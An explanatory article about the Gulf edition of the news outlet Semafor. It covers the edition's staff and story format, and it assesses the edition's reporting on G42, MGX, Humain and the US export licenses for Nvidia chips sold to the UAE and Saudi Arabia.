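# Semafor Gulf and its reporting on UAE and Saudi AI ambitions

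## What is Semafor Gulf, and who runs it?

Semafor Gulf is a newsletter, a section of a news website and a series of events about business, money and power on the Arabian Peninsula. Its publisher is Semafor, a US news company that the journalist Ben Smith and the media executive Justin Smith (no relation) started in October 2022. Semafor Gulf launched on 16 September 2024. Its coverage includes the attempt by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to use their oil wealth to gain a place in the artificial intelligence industry. It reports on the state-backed companies that build data centers, the funds that buy stakes in American AI developers, and the US government permits that both countries need to buy the best chips.

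Semafor's co-founder Ben Smith was the first editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed News and then the media columnist of The New York Times, and his co-founder, Justin Smith, ran Bloomberg Media, according to AllSides, a site that rates media bias. The idea for the company dates from January 2018, when Justin asked Ben at Davos whether the industry had room for a new independent global news outlet, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Semafor Gulf became the company's third edition, after those for the US and sub-Saharan Africa.

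### The founders' case

Justin Smith and Ben Smith explained their reasoning two months before the launch, in Arab News' *Semafor to launch Gulf edition as third instalment in global expansion* (2024). Justin Smith argued that most big English-language news organisations began as American or British newspapers for readers at home. He said they still send correspondents abroad to report back, and sell the result to the rest of the world almost as an afterthought. Ben Smith said such outlets treat the Gulf as exotic and keep rediscovering the changes in Saudi Arabia as if nobody had heard of them. Semafor would write for people who live in the region or follow it closely, and assume they already knew the basics.

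This narrow readership is deliberate. "We are not a mass news brand," said Justin Smith, who wanted the "leadership class". Mohammed Sergie, the edition's editor, said they chose a newsletter because corporate and political leaders live in their email. Average readers, who do not, were not the target, he said. Arab News, a Saudi daily, reported these claims without including a skeptic's view, and its editor-in-chief, Faisal Abbas, was on Semafor Gulf's first list of columnists.

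Semafor Gulf's audience has stayed small. Sergie (2026), in *Semafor Gulf and a golden age under fire*, put it at nearly 40,000 readers in March 2026, while Semafor's Africa edition already had more than 100,000 subscriptions in 2024. Semafor's ambition in the Gulf has still grown. Ben Smith told Tobitt (2026), in *Semafor wants to be ‘business outlet of record in the Gulf’*, that he now wants Semafor to be "the business outlet of record in the Gulf".

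### Staff and schedule

Sergie has edited Semafor Gulf from the start. He began his career in the UAE, set up the Dow Jones bureau in Saudi Arabia in 2008, and later edited energy and commodities coverage at Bloomberg, where he was also the only reporter in Qatar (Pattni, 2024, *Semafor launches in the Middle East, appoints editorial leadership*). Two reporters joined him for the launch. Kelsey Warner, who had edited UAE coverage for the business newsletter The Circuit, covered Abu Dhabi. Sarah Dadouch, who had worked in Beirut for The Washington Post after earlier postings for Reuters, covered Saudi Arabia (Roush, 2024, *Semafor hires Dadouch to cover Saudi region*).

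New staff have since taken over the Saudi coverage. Manal Albarakati joined in May 2025 from Arab News, where she had been AI editor, according to MediaSource's *Semafor appoints new Saudi Arabia Reporter* (2025). Matthew Martin followed in July as Saudi Arabia bureau chief. He had been Bloomberg's chief correspondent for sovereign wealth funds in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Arab News' *Semafor appoints Saudi Arabia bureau chief as part of regional expansion* (2025), and he took on the same subject worldwide for Semafor. His background is relevant to AI coverage because state investment funds own or finance most of the Gulf's AI companies. *Semafor Accelerates Gulf Editorial and Commercial Presence* (Keidan, 2026) named Sergie, Martin, Albarakati and Warner when it described the team in April 2026, but not Dadouch, who has probably left.

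The other four were still at work well into 2026. Martin (2026) wrote about war and Saudi debt on 23 October in *Saudi crown prince grapples with the limits of his power*. Albarakati (2026) had a byline in August on *Israeli textbook watchdog commends Saudi education reforms*, and Press Gazette named Sergie as editor in July. Semafor's *Kelsey Warner* page listed her as a reporter in June, and six of its 18 stories concerned AI, so she is the closest the edition has to an AI correspondent in the region. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor at the time of the launch, was not on the Gulf team but shared its first AI stories with Warner, according to the welcome note Semafor (2024) published on opening day. The newest senior hire is Ed Clowes, who ran Sky News' Middle East business program for five years. He became Gulf news editor in July 2026, working from London, according to MediaSource's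 *Semafor appoints Gulf News Editor to lead regional expansion* (2026).

Published counts of the newsroom's size differ. Arab News' *Semafor targets Gulf expansion after first profitable year* (2026) reported eight journalists in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in January 2026, and its *Semafor Gulf ‘doubles down’ on growth amid regional conflict, CEO says* (2026) put the figure at 11 in April. In July, Tobitt counted five staff journalists across the region, plus five columnists. The larger numbers may include columnists, or editors based elsewhere. Justin Smith forecast in April that Semafor would soon have the third-largest newsgathering operation of any global news brand in the Gulf, behind Bloomberg and Reuters, but this rests on his own estimate.

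The newsletter began with three issues a week. In mid-March 2026, Sergie wrote that it had reached four and would soon go to five. The US and Israel were then two weeks into their war with Iran, Iranian missiles and drones were hitting Gulf countries, and he and some of his colleagues had temporarily moved away with their families. At the start of April, Justin Smith promised the fifth day "in weeks, not months", but at the beginning of July it was still due that summer. Press Gazette reported on 23 July that the newsletter had gone to five days a week.

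AI is only one of the subjects those issues cover. A run of 18 headlines on Semafor's Gulf front page in late October 2026 included ones about the closure of Riyadh's airport, women's soccer, gas exports and a Dubai frequent-flyer scheme, but none about the region's main AI companies or their chips.

### How a Semafor story is laid out

Semafor breaks its longer articles into labelled parts, a format it calls the Semaform. Chua (2022), in *What is a Semaform, anyway?*, gave the reason when she was the company's executive editor: ordinary news stories weave fact and analysis together so tightly that readers cannot tell them apart. The parts are these:

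- **The News** holds the undisputed facts. When Semafor believes it has the story first, the label becomes **The Scoop**, as the Columbia Journalism Review observed at the launch.
- **The reporter's View**, usually under the writer's first name, holds the analysis.
- **Room for Disagreement** gives the counterargument.
- **The View From** adds the perspective of another place or party.
- **Notable** links to good work on the subject by other outlets.

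Headlines also carry tags, chiefly "Exclusive" and "View". New readers can easily read too much into "Exclusive". *General Atlantic says ‘biggest mistake’ would be pulling back on Gulf deals* (Martin, 2026) has both the "Exclusive" tag and the "Scoop" label, and reports that the head of an American private equity firm told Semafor he would go on investing in the Gulf. The tag is accurate because nobody else had the interview, but a scoop of this sort reports a statement the subject wanted to make rather than a fact someone wanted to keep quiet.

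Not every piece has every part. Sergie's March essay, which argued that the Gulf would come through the war with its ambitions intact, has a View and a Notable but no Room for Disagreement, which would have been useful. Most newsletter items are too short for labels. Semafor's communications staff also use the same headings, including "The News", for company announcements, so the layout alone does not show that a page is journalism.

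### The first issue, item by item

Ben Smith (2024) opened the first newsletter by promising both original stories and "key reads from across regional and global media". Readers can see the proportion of each from the newsletter's credits.

| Item | Subject | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia chips for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company | A news summary that recalls Semafor's own report of the week before and credits The Information for a detail on OpenAI's fundraising |
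| 2 | ALTÉRRA, Abu Dhabi's $30 billion climate fund | Sergie's interview with its chief executive; the only item tagged "Semafor Exclusive" |
| 3 | Qatar's $4 billion gas-platform contract | A contract award, with industry figures |
| 4 | What a second Trump term would cost the Gulf | A column for Semafor by Hadley Gamble, an anchor at the broadcaster Al Arabiya |
| 5 | Saudi deficits | A report by the ratings agency S&P |
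| 6 | The UAE as mediator | Official announcements, with a few lines of context |
| 7 | Manchester City's hearing over financial charges | A public proceeding, explained for newcomers |

The next section, *Kaman* (colloquial Arabic for "also"), had ten briefs of a sentence or two on deals, technology, airlines and exhibitions. Three credited other news organisations: one on a stake in the fintech company Revolut (the Financial Times and Bloomberg), one on a data center that the chip startup Groq was planning with the Saudi oil company Aramco (Bloomberg), and one on a Dubai news startup (Variety). The issue ended with an item on Dubai's pistachio chocolate.

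One interview and one opinion column were new, and the lead item relied on reporting that Semafor had published days earlier. The other four numbered items repackaged public information. The email's preview line advertised "exclusive stories about Abu Dhabi's AI ambitions", but the AI item carried no exclusive tag. None of this is improper, since the founders had said from the beginning that they would combine curation with reporting, and the issue credits its sources. Readers can check the credit at the end of a line to see whether a fact is Semafor's own discovery or somebody else's. In its second issue, two days later, Semafor (2024) covered, for example, a $30 billion data center investment vehicle involving BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi fund in a *Kaman* brief credited to the Financial Times and Bloomberg.

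### The companies and the chip licenses

G42, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed and Mubadala recur in the edition's AI coverage. G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it, and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, owns part of it. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. *Semafor Gulf launches today with inaugural editorial team* (Pattni, 2024) disclosed that G42 was also one of Semafor Gulf's launch partners, meaning it had a commercial deal with the edition when it opened.

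MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund in that BlackRock deal, is an investor rather than a builder like G42. Mubadala and G42 set it up in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs it. By early 2026 it held stakes in the competing American AI developers OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

Humain is the Saudi counterpart, though it combines the two roles. The kingdom launched it in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, its main sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans large data centers, develops its own AI products and invests in foreign startups. Semafor reported in early 2026 that Humain had joined a $900 million funding round for the American company Luma AI.

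All of these plans depend on chips designed by American companies, above all Nvidia, and the US government controls their export. Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the license requirement to more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because it feared that China would gain access to the chips through the Gulf. A buyer there could resell the hardware to China, or keep it and rent its computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. G42 drew particular suspicion because it had used Chinese equipment, which it removed to satisfy Washington, as Semafor reported in September 2024.

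An export license permits a particular sale. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, and states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. Officials can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions on security and reporting. An AI agreement between governments does not replace this step, so the chips for a Gulf data center can arrive many months after the center is announced.

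The largest step so far in the two countries' favor came on 19 November 2025, during Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. Middle East AI News gave the combined limit in its headline, *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. The limit is on computing power, so a company that chose weaker chips could buy more of them. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the decision as part of a policy he calls "Compute Diplomacy", which took shape when President Trump signed AI agreements in the Gulf in May 2025.

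Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) says that Bloomberg News reported the approval before the department confirmed it. The approval let the companies buy chips up to a limit if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not mean that any chips had been installed in a data center. G42 has since presented a system for monitoring the American chips it holds.

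## What has it reported about the UAE's G42 and MGX?

Semafor published its first big story about G42 a few days before the Gulf edition opened, and has returned to it repeatedly in later coverage of the company. Reed Albergotti (2024) and Kelsey Warner reported from Abu Dhabi that the US had approved the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year, which nobody had previously reported. G42 was just starting to install the chips, including a sizable order of H100s, which AI developers everywhere were then trying to buy.

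Semafor's report of the approval relied on one unnamed "person with knowledge of the matter." G42 and Nvidia declined to comment, and the version in Semafor's technology newsletter quotes no US official. That is thin sourcing for a claim about a government decision, although a single person in the right job would know whether the license existed.

### How G42 reassured Washington

Most of the story explains what G42 did to get the license. According to Albergotti and Warner, the company had taken these steps:

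- It built its new data centers only with Western hardware, in case Chinese equipment contained a hidden way in. It also stripped Chinese parts out of its older data centers, even parts that were unplugged.
- It kept the servers physically separate from the buildings' other systems, such as security cameras and cooling, so that a hacker who broke into a camera would find it harder to reach the chips.
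- It screened customers, workers and visitors, and did not let Chinese nationals work at the sites.
- It monitored activity in real time, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a model large enough to worry national security officials.
- It hired contractors that work for the US Defense Department to attack its defenses and find the holes.

The monitoring addresses the risk from customers who rent the chips remotely, which locks and guards cannot address. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while chatbot traffic rises and falls with user demand. An operator can often tell the two apart without reading the customer's data.

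Semafor attributed the rules for new buildings to "people familiar with the matter" and gave no separate source for most of the other details. All the details make G42 look good, so they probably came from people close to the company. Semafor's description of the encryption as "military-level FIPS 140-2" also makes it sound more impressive than it is, because FIPS 140-2 is a standard for US federal agencies in general and many ordinary commercial products meet it. An outside security specialist could have told readers which of these measures were unusual.

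When Semafor launched its Gulf edition, the lead item called the approval "a major coup" for the UAE, and Ben Smith described the scoop as "market-moving". Semafor's later stories about G42 routinely mentioned the safeguards as background.

### More computing power in the US than at home

Semafor's next G42 scoop, *G42’s US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* (October 2024), cited Talal Al Kaissi, then the company's acting chief global affairs officer, who put its capacity in California, Texas and Minnesota at 21 exaflops, or 21 quintillion calculations a second. G42 had five exaflops in the UAE. Most of the American capacity was in Condor Galaxy, a network of supercomputers that G42 was still building with the California chipmaker Cerebras. Al Kaissi expected the network to reach 36 exaflops by the end of the year.

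Export controls apply to chips that leave the US, so G42 could train models there while it waited for permission to bring more hardware to the UAE. It had already trained Jais, its Arabic language model, in the US.

The figures are G42's own count of its machines. They are also easy to misread because Semafor illustrated the story with a photograph of Frontier, a US government supercomputer rated at just over one exaflop for high-precision scientific arithmetic. Makers of AI systems usually count faster, less precise operations, so 21 of their exaflops are not equivalent to about 20 Frontiers. The ratio between G42's American and Emirati sites is more informative than either total, provided the company measured both the same way.

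The rest of the story drew on Cerebras' IPO filings. G42 had bought about 1% of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021 and had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares. It also accounted for 87% of Cerebras' revenue in the first half of 2024, a dependence that Cerebras listed as its top risk. Reuters had reported that the IPO was on hold while US officials reviewed G42's stake on national security grounds. The officials cleared the stake on 31 March 2025, according to the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, who objected to the decision.

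### The campus in Abu Dhabi

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced the UAE–US AI Campus, a data center site in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The campus was expected to move much more of G42's computing to the UAE. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX backed the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE.

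In September, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that G42 had not signed any customers for the remaining four gigawatts, citing one person with direct knowledge of the talks. Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were discussing becoming tenants, the person said, and Google and Microsoft were the furthest along. This is one of Semafor's better G42 stories because it reported that 80% of a project two governments had celebrated in May had no committed users, a fact the company had little reason to advertise.

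The same person said that G42 wanted some of the campus's chips to come from AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras. This was less surprising because Semafor had already written in 2024 about G42's deals with all three. A newer idea was the "digital embassy", in which a foreign government would keep its data in the UAE to protect it from disasters and cyberattacks, or because energy and land cost less there. Under "Room for Disagreement", Semafor discussed whether enthusiasm for AI in general was cooling, but not the harder question of whether American companies would want to put so much capacity in the Gulf.

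In July 2026, the US published a list of American firms that could bring advanced chips to the UAE without a license. All five of the interested companies were on it, which supports the earlier list but doesn't mean that any of them is a tenant.

#### G42 asks to own its chips

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US had approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, which was a setback for G42. Semafor's follow-up, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), consisted mainly of G42's reply. A spokesperson said the company had "gold-standard" security and could safely own the most advanced chips as well as house them for others.

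Semafor labelled this a scoop, but Bloomberg had broken the news, and several paragraphs on locks, encryption and screening repeated the 2024 story almost word for word. The article added an argument that G42's security already met industry standards, so the company had few improvements left to offer American officials who distrusted China. Rachel Ziemba, a New York risk analyst, suggested that the delay might simply be because the Trump administration was short of staff time. The article included no comment from the officials who distrusted China and had no "Room for Disagreement" section.

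G42 got the approval it wanted within six weeks, when the Commerce Department cleared the sale of up to 35,000 chips on 19 November. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's export office was still "engaging" with the company about the security requirements. G42 said in a press release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips.

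#### How far 35,000 chips go

Two days later, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) added an interview with Al Kaissi, who had flown nearly a million miles between Abu Dhabi and Washington to secure the deal. He was about to go back because the campus was "going to require a lot more". Most outlets could report the approval from the department's statement, but the interview also showed that G42 regarded the approved chips as a first batch.

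A rough calculation supports him. A chip of this kind needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 35,000 of them would use around 70 megawatts. If the department was counting Nvidia's paired processors as one unit, the figure would be nearer 140 megawatts. The first part of Stargate UAE alone has a capacity of 200 megawatts. Semafor's opening claim that G42 had secured the chips it needed for the campus's first phase therefore looks overstated, unless partners such as Oracle bring their own.

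At the end of 2025, Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* reported that Stargate UAE's first phase was on schedule to open in 2026. It had still not opened on 26 October 2026, when EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts "are expected to operate in 2026". This suggests that the schedule had become tight, but the evidence is weak because EconoTimes is a minor site.

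### The stalled data center in Kenya

Semafor's most critical reporting on G42 concerns a planned data center in Kenya. Microsoft and G42 promised the $1 billion project, which would run on geothermal power, in May 2024, during a state visit to Washington by Kenya's president, William Ruto. It was their first joint project after Microsoft bought a stake in G42. They planned to open about 100 megawatts of capacity in 2026 and eventually reach one gigawatt.

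Semafor reported in September 2025 that the project had stalled. The developers had not broken ground and were struggling to find a business case, as the business newsletter EnterpriseAM recalled when other outlets took up the story eight months later. Three explanations for the delay then appeared within about two weeks:

| Who gave it | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Ruto, in a speech | The data center would need a third of Kenya's installed power capacity |
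| Kenyan officials who spoke anonymously to Semafor | The National Treasury did not approve a proposal to fund the project |
| People who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg | Kenya could not guarantee to pay for as much capacity each year as Microsoft wanted |

Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (6 May 2026) led with Ruto's explanation, the weakest of the three. The site would have needed a third of Kenya's roughly 3,000 megawatts only after years of expansion to one gigawatt, and the first phase would have taken about 3%. Semafor noted that Ruto was also seeking support at the time for a $38 billion plan to pay for power plants and other infrastructure. The data center was a convenient example for his case.

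Five days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported the dispute over guaranteed payments. Semafor had the main elements first, but Bloomberg identified the demand that connects them. A project without a business case needs someone to promise to pay for it. The companies asked the Kenyan government, and the Treasury would not commit the money.

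The two newsrooms also differed on whether the project was over. In *China’s Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa*, Semafor Africa's managing editor, Akwagyiram (2026), wrote that Ruto's remarks "confirm our scoop" that the data center "won't go ahead". That claim is overstated. Semafor's own summary of the 2025 report described the project as stalled, and its news story the day before had called the project "unlikely" to proceed. John Tanui, the senior civil servant at Kenya's information ministry, told Bloomberg that talks were continuing, according to Tolomia (2026) in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*. Kenya's technology envoy added that Ruto was describing an energy problem and had not cancelled anything. A smaller, 60-megawatt data center with a local developer was still under discussion.

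Semafor still deserves credit for reporting the delay eight months before Bloomberg's account, even though the company had a commercial relationship with its Gulf edition. The Gulf newsletter also included the failure among the "reality checks" in its review of 2025.

### MGX: mostly other people's news

Semafor Gulf reported three of the biggest stories about MGX second-hand, including its September 2024 partnership with BlackRock and its fundraising. Citing Bloomberg, it reported that MGX had raised around $50 billion for AI investments from regional sovereign wealth funds and global investors.

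Semafor added only a little background to the fundraising item and the judgment that the sum showed Abu Dhabi's "credibility as an investor". The background wrongly describes G42 as a fund. Semafor Gulf's first issue had called MGX a "$100 billion technology fund", twice the amount in the later item. The larger figure may have been a target, but readers could not tell from the two items.

#### The Trump-linked coin

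The third, more delicate story was about MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in March 2025. On 2 May Semafor (2025) reported that MGX would pay with USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that Donald Trump backs. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, here one dollar. The issuer holds the buyers' money in reserve and normally keeps the interest, so a $2 billion purchase is very profitable for it.

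This was public information. Zach Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty, had announced it at a conference in Dubai, on a panel with the president's son Eric. The item ran third in the newsletter and was two paragraphs long. Semafor was open about the people involved: it identified Witkoff as the son of Trump's Middle East envoy, and said that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had served prison time and wanted a pardon from Trump. (He received one that October.)

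The item did not explain how the issuer would make money from the deal, or address whether an Abu Dhabi state investor should be giving business to the US president's company while the UAE wanted his government to allow more chip exports. Yet the item directly above it, about an Emirati data center firm, mentioned that the administration was considering scrapping the Biden-era limits on those exports to the Gulf. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, the company that most wanted the chips.

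The Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later made the connection explicit. They wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, had joined World Liberty's board after an Emirati investment in the company, and that a third G42 executive had become World Liberty's strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. They also listed decisions by Trump that had benefited the UAE. The document is partisan, and the order of events does not prove that anyone traded chips for crypto business. But the overlap of people and timing was newsworthy, and a natural subject for a newsletter about "business, money and power."

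### The July 2026 rule

The US gave the UAE most of what it wanted on 10 July 2026, when it moved the country into the group of trading partners that face the fewest export restrictions under a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Next Web described the change as a move from a tier that contains China and Yemen to one with India, South Korea and European states. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked it to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

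A move of this kind would normally have ended the enforcement of chip licensing for the whole country. The Commerce Department kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted particular buyers:

- UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a license, but state-owned companies do not share this exemption.
- Eight American companies can too, along with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
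- G42 and its cloud computing company, Core42, have the same access, but only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
- MGX still needs licenses, but the department "intends to favorably review" applications that involve it.

For G42, this largely resolved Al Kaissi's complaint from the previous November, at least for nine months. Al Kaissi, by then Core42's chief executive, publicly defended the rule against commentary he considered inaccurate. He argued that it would make AI more secure, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

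G42 had also voluntarily given American officials a way to confirm that nobody was using its clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules, according to The Next Web. The monitoring that Semafor described in 2024 was an earlier system that let G42 watch its customers.

### Would G42 become American?

The April deadline gives G42 a strong reason to change its ownership. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-July that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an article in the Dubai daily Al Bayan. Bloomberg reported that G42 was exploring selling a majority stake or creating a new American entity, and had held preliminary talks with possible buyers, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*. Neither plan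 was final, and G42 had not confirmed a deal.

Creating a new legal entity in the US could leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control, while selling a majority stake would put Abu Dhabi's main AI company under foreign control. The rule requires G42 to "become" a US company but doesn't specify which of these would be enough.

The Journal also reported in July on the CIA's part in G42's rehabilitation. American intelligence had worried about the company for years. The New York Times reported in 2023, according to The Decoder, that the CIA had compiled a classified profile of Peng Xiao and that officials feared even Americans' genetic data could reach China through G42. That year the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer for more than two decades, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the US could trust G42. He ended up helping the Emiratis address Washington's concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post, which summarized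 the Journal's report.

In Semafor's September 2024 scoop, Albergotti and Warner credited the approval to G42's years of investment in security. If the Journal is right, the company also had an experienced American intelligence officer to help it understand what Washington wanted.

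## What has it reported about Saudi Arabia's Humain and about data centers in wartime?

Semafor's Saudi AI coverage also began with a story about Nvidia chips, days before the Gulf edition launched. In *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (2024), Albergotti reported from Riyadh on 11 September that Washington was considering letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to the kingdom. Washington approved sales 14 months later, but of a newer chip and to Humain, a company that did not exist when he wrote.

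### How close was "closer"?

Albergotti reported from the kingdom's AI summit, where Saudi officials mingled with people from Google, Qualcomm and Groq, a California chip company. He attributed the main claim to "people familiar with the matter." Attendees, including some from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, told him the country was trying to satisfy American security demands as soon as possible. One person who knew Saudi policy said the government expected shipments of H200s, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Commerce Department would not discuss specific licenses.

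Saudi officials and American suppliers both wanted the sale, and Albergotti did not identify anyone who would have a say in it. He also reported that Riyadh was keeping China as an option in case the US cut it off, which Saudi Arabia might want a reluctant US to hear. His "Room for Disagreement" section quoted doubts about whether Saudi Arabia could become a technology hub, but nothing on why Washington might hold back.

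In January 2025 the Biden administration limited chip exports to most countries, including Saudi Arabia, and the Trump administration withdrew the limits in May, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain*. Humain was still waiting at the end of October, when its chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised never to buy from the Chinese company Huawei, as Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported. The November approval covered GB300s rather than H200s. Amin announced the first delivery of Nvidia chips on 29 December, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025).

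Semafor was right about the direction, but it gave no date for "closer", so the claim could hardly turn out to be wrong. An application is under consideration from the day the US receives it until the day the US decides, and in this case an election came in between. Unless a story of this kind specifies the remaining step, who will take it and when, readers mainly learn what the buyer hopes for.

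Albergotti also saw a "decisive shift toward the US camp" at the summit. That description has proved more accurate for hardware than for software. In *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026), Amin said that under the deal with Washington, Humain will not let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its machines. It will still run Chinese open models for customers, which he said the deal allows.

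### Humain chooses Groq

In May 2025 Semafor reported that Humain had picked Groq for inference and appointed Amin, the former head of oil company Aramco's digital arm, as its chief. The story cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to OODA Loop's *Saudi’s new AI firm picks US chipmaker Groq for inference*. Groq says its chips, an alternative to Nvidia's graphics processors, answer individual prompts faster. Saudi Arabia had committed $1.5 billion to Groq in February, and Groq planned to expand its data center in the Saudi city of Dammam.

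The scoop was accurate. Groq confirmed that it was "an official inference provider" for Humain, a phrase that allowed for other suppliers. That August, Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI’s new models with Groq* (2025) reported that the two companies were offering OpenAI's open models together.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff. Groq said that the license was non-exclusive and that it would stay independent and keep running its cloud service as before. *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) put the deal's reported value at around $20 billion. Nvidia launched its own system based on the designs, the Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026, and *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that it was in full production by August.

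Humain probably lost little at first, because the existing service continued. The longer-term effect is larger, because many of the people who would have designed Groq's next chips now work for Nvidia, so Humain's alternative to Nvidia has become partly an Nvidia product. Groq has meanwhile become a cloud company. Groq (2026) reported 13 data centers, some in the Middle East, and a target of 200 megawatts by 2027. It sells inference, as Humain does, so the two partners may compete for customers.

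In September 2026 Martin still listed Groq among the "US tech giants" with which Humain had deals, but did not mention Nvidia's part in Groq's future, which would have been a useful update for readers who remembered the original scoop.

### What "sold out" means

In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that Humain had sold all the capacity at its existing data centers and those under construction. He said only about 1% of its customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia. Semafor called the demand "a shot in the arm" for the kingdom's plan to sell cheap computing to the world.

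The claim to have sold out is hard to assess without knowing how much capacity Humain has, and Semafor noted lower in the story that the company had not disclosed this. The story gave Humain's targets of 1.9 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030 and six gigawatts by 2034. The only nearer-term figure was for a 100-megawatt data center due in 2026, for which Amin said he had secured the power. Semafor also linked to a Bloomberg column warning that the kingdom could repeat China's boom, in which nearly 80% of computing power goes unused.

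Amin made a similar claim a year later to Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*: "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed." According to the same interview, Humain builds some of its data centers to order for the biggest cloud companies, which bring their own chips, and lenders want to know who the customer is before they lend. A developer that waits for a signed customer before it builds will always have sold its capacity in advance. The statement is still good news for Humain because it means customers are signing, but it is little evidence of how many more are waiting.

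### The deals of November 2025

Semafor's preview of Humain's Washington announcements was more precise than the 2024 chip story. *Saudi set to announce slew of AI deals with US firms* (18 November 2025) reported that Humain would announce deals the next day with Amazon, AMD, xAI and the data center company Global AI. Semafor expected the deals to follow US approval of a large chip sale, but cautioned that it was unclear how many would be new and how many would only record progress on those from May.

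The approval and the announcements came on schedule. HUMAIN (2025) presented a plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia processors over three years, with xAI, Global AI and Amazon as partners. Fortune (2025) reported the details of the Amazon and xAI deals. The caution about novelty was justified:

| Partner | Already public in May 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A $5 billion "AI Zone" | 150,000 Nvidia chips for the zone, in Riyadh |
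| xAI | Talks about joint projects | A 500-megawatt data center |
| AMD | A chip deal | A joint venture with Humain and Cisco, aiming for up to one gigawatt by 2030 |

xAI's data center was the most substantial new item, while Amazon mostly added detail to an old one. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) said the zone would also use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

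Semafor's phrase "multi-gigawatt data center buildouts" is only just accurate. The xAI site and the AMD venture's goal add up to 1.5 gigawatts, and 150,000 chips at about two kilowatts each would add 0.3, for a total of 1.8. Humain has approval for 35,000 chips, only about 6% of the 600,000 it plans to deploy. Some of the 600,000 will go to American data centers, which need no export license, and partners such as Amazon can apply for their own licenses, but Humain will still need Washington to approve many more chips. In September 2026 Amin told Martin he saw no obstacles to getting the chips, though the exact terms of the agreement between the two governments were still not public.

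### A bigger fund, and a search for money

Martin's September 2026 exclusive covered Humain's plan for what the headline called a "giant global VC fund". Amin said Humain would launch the fund by the end of the year, possibly with more than the $10 billion it had planned, and open offices in the US, France and the UK. He credited the larger ambition to a $3 billion investment in xAI that February, before xAI merged with SpaceX and the combined company went public, and said the investment "was a home run". Martin added that the Public Investment Fund, Humain's parent, had disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, but that figure does not show how much Humain itself made.

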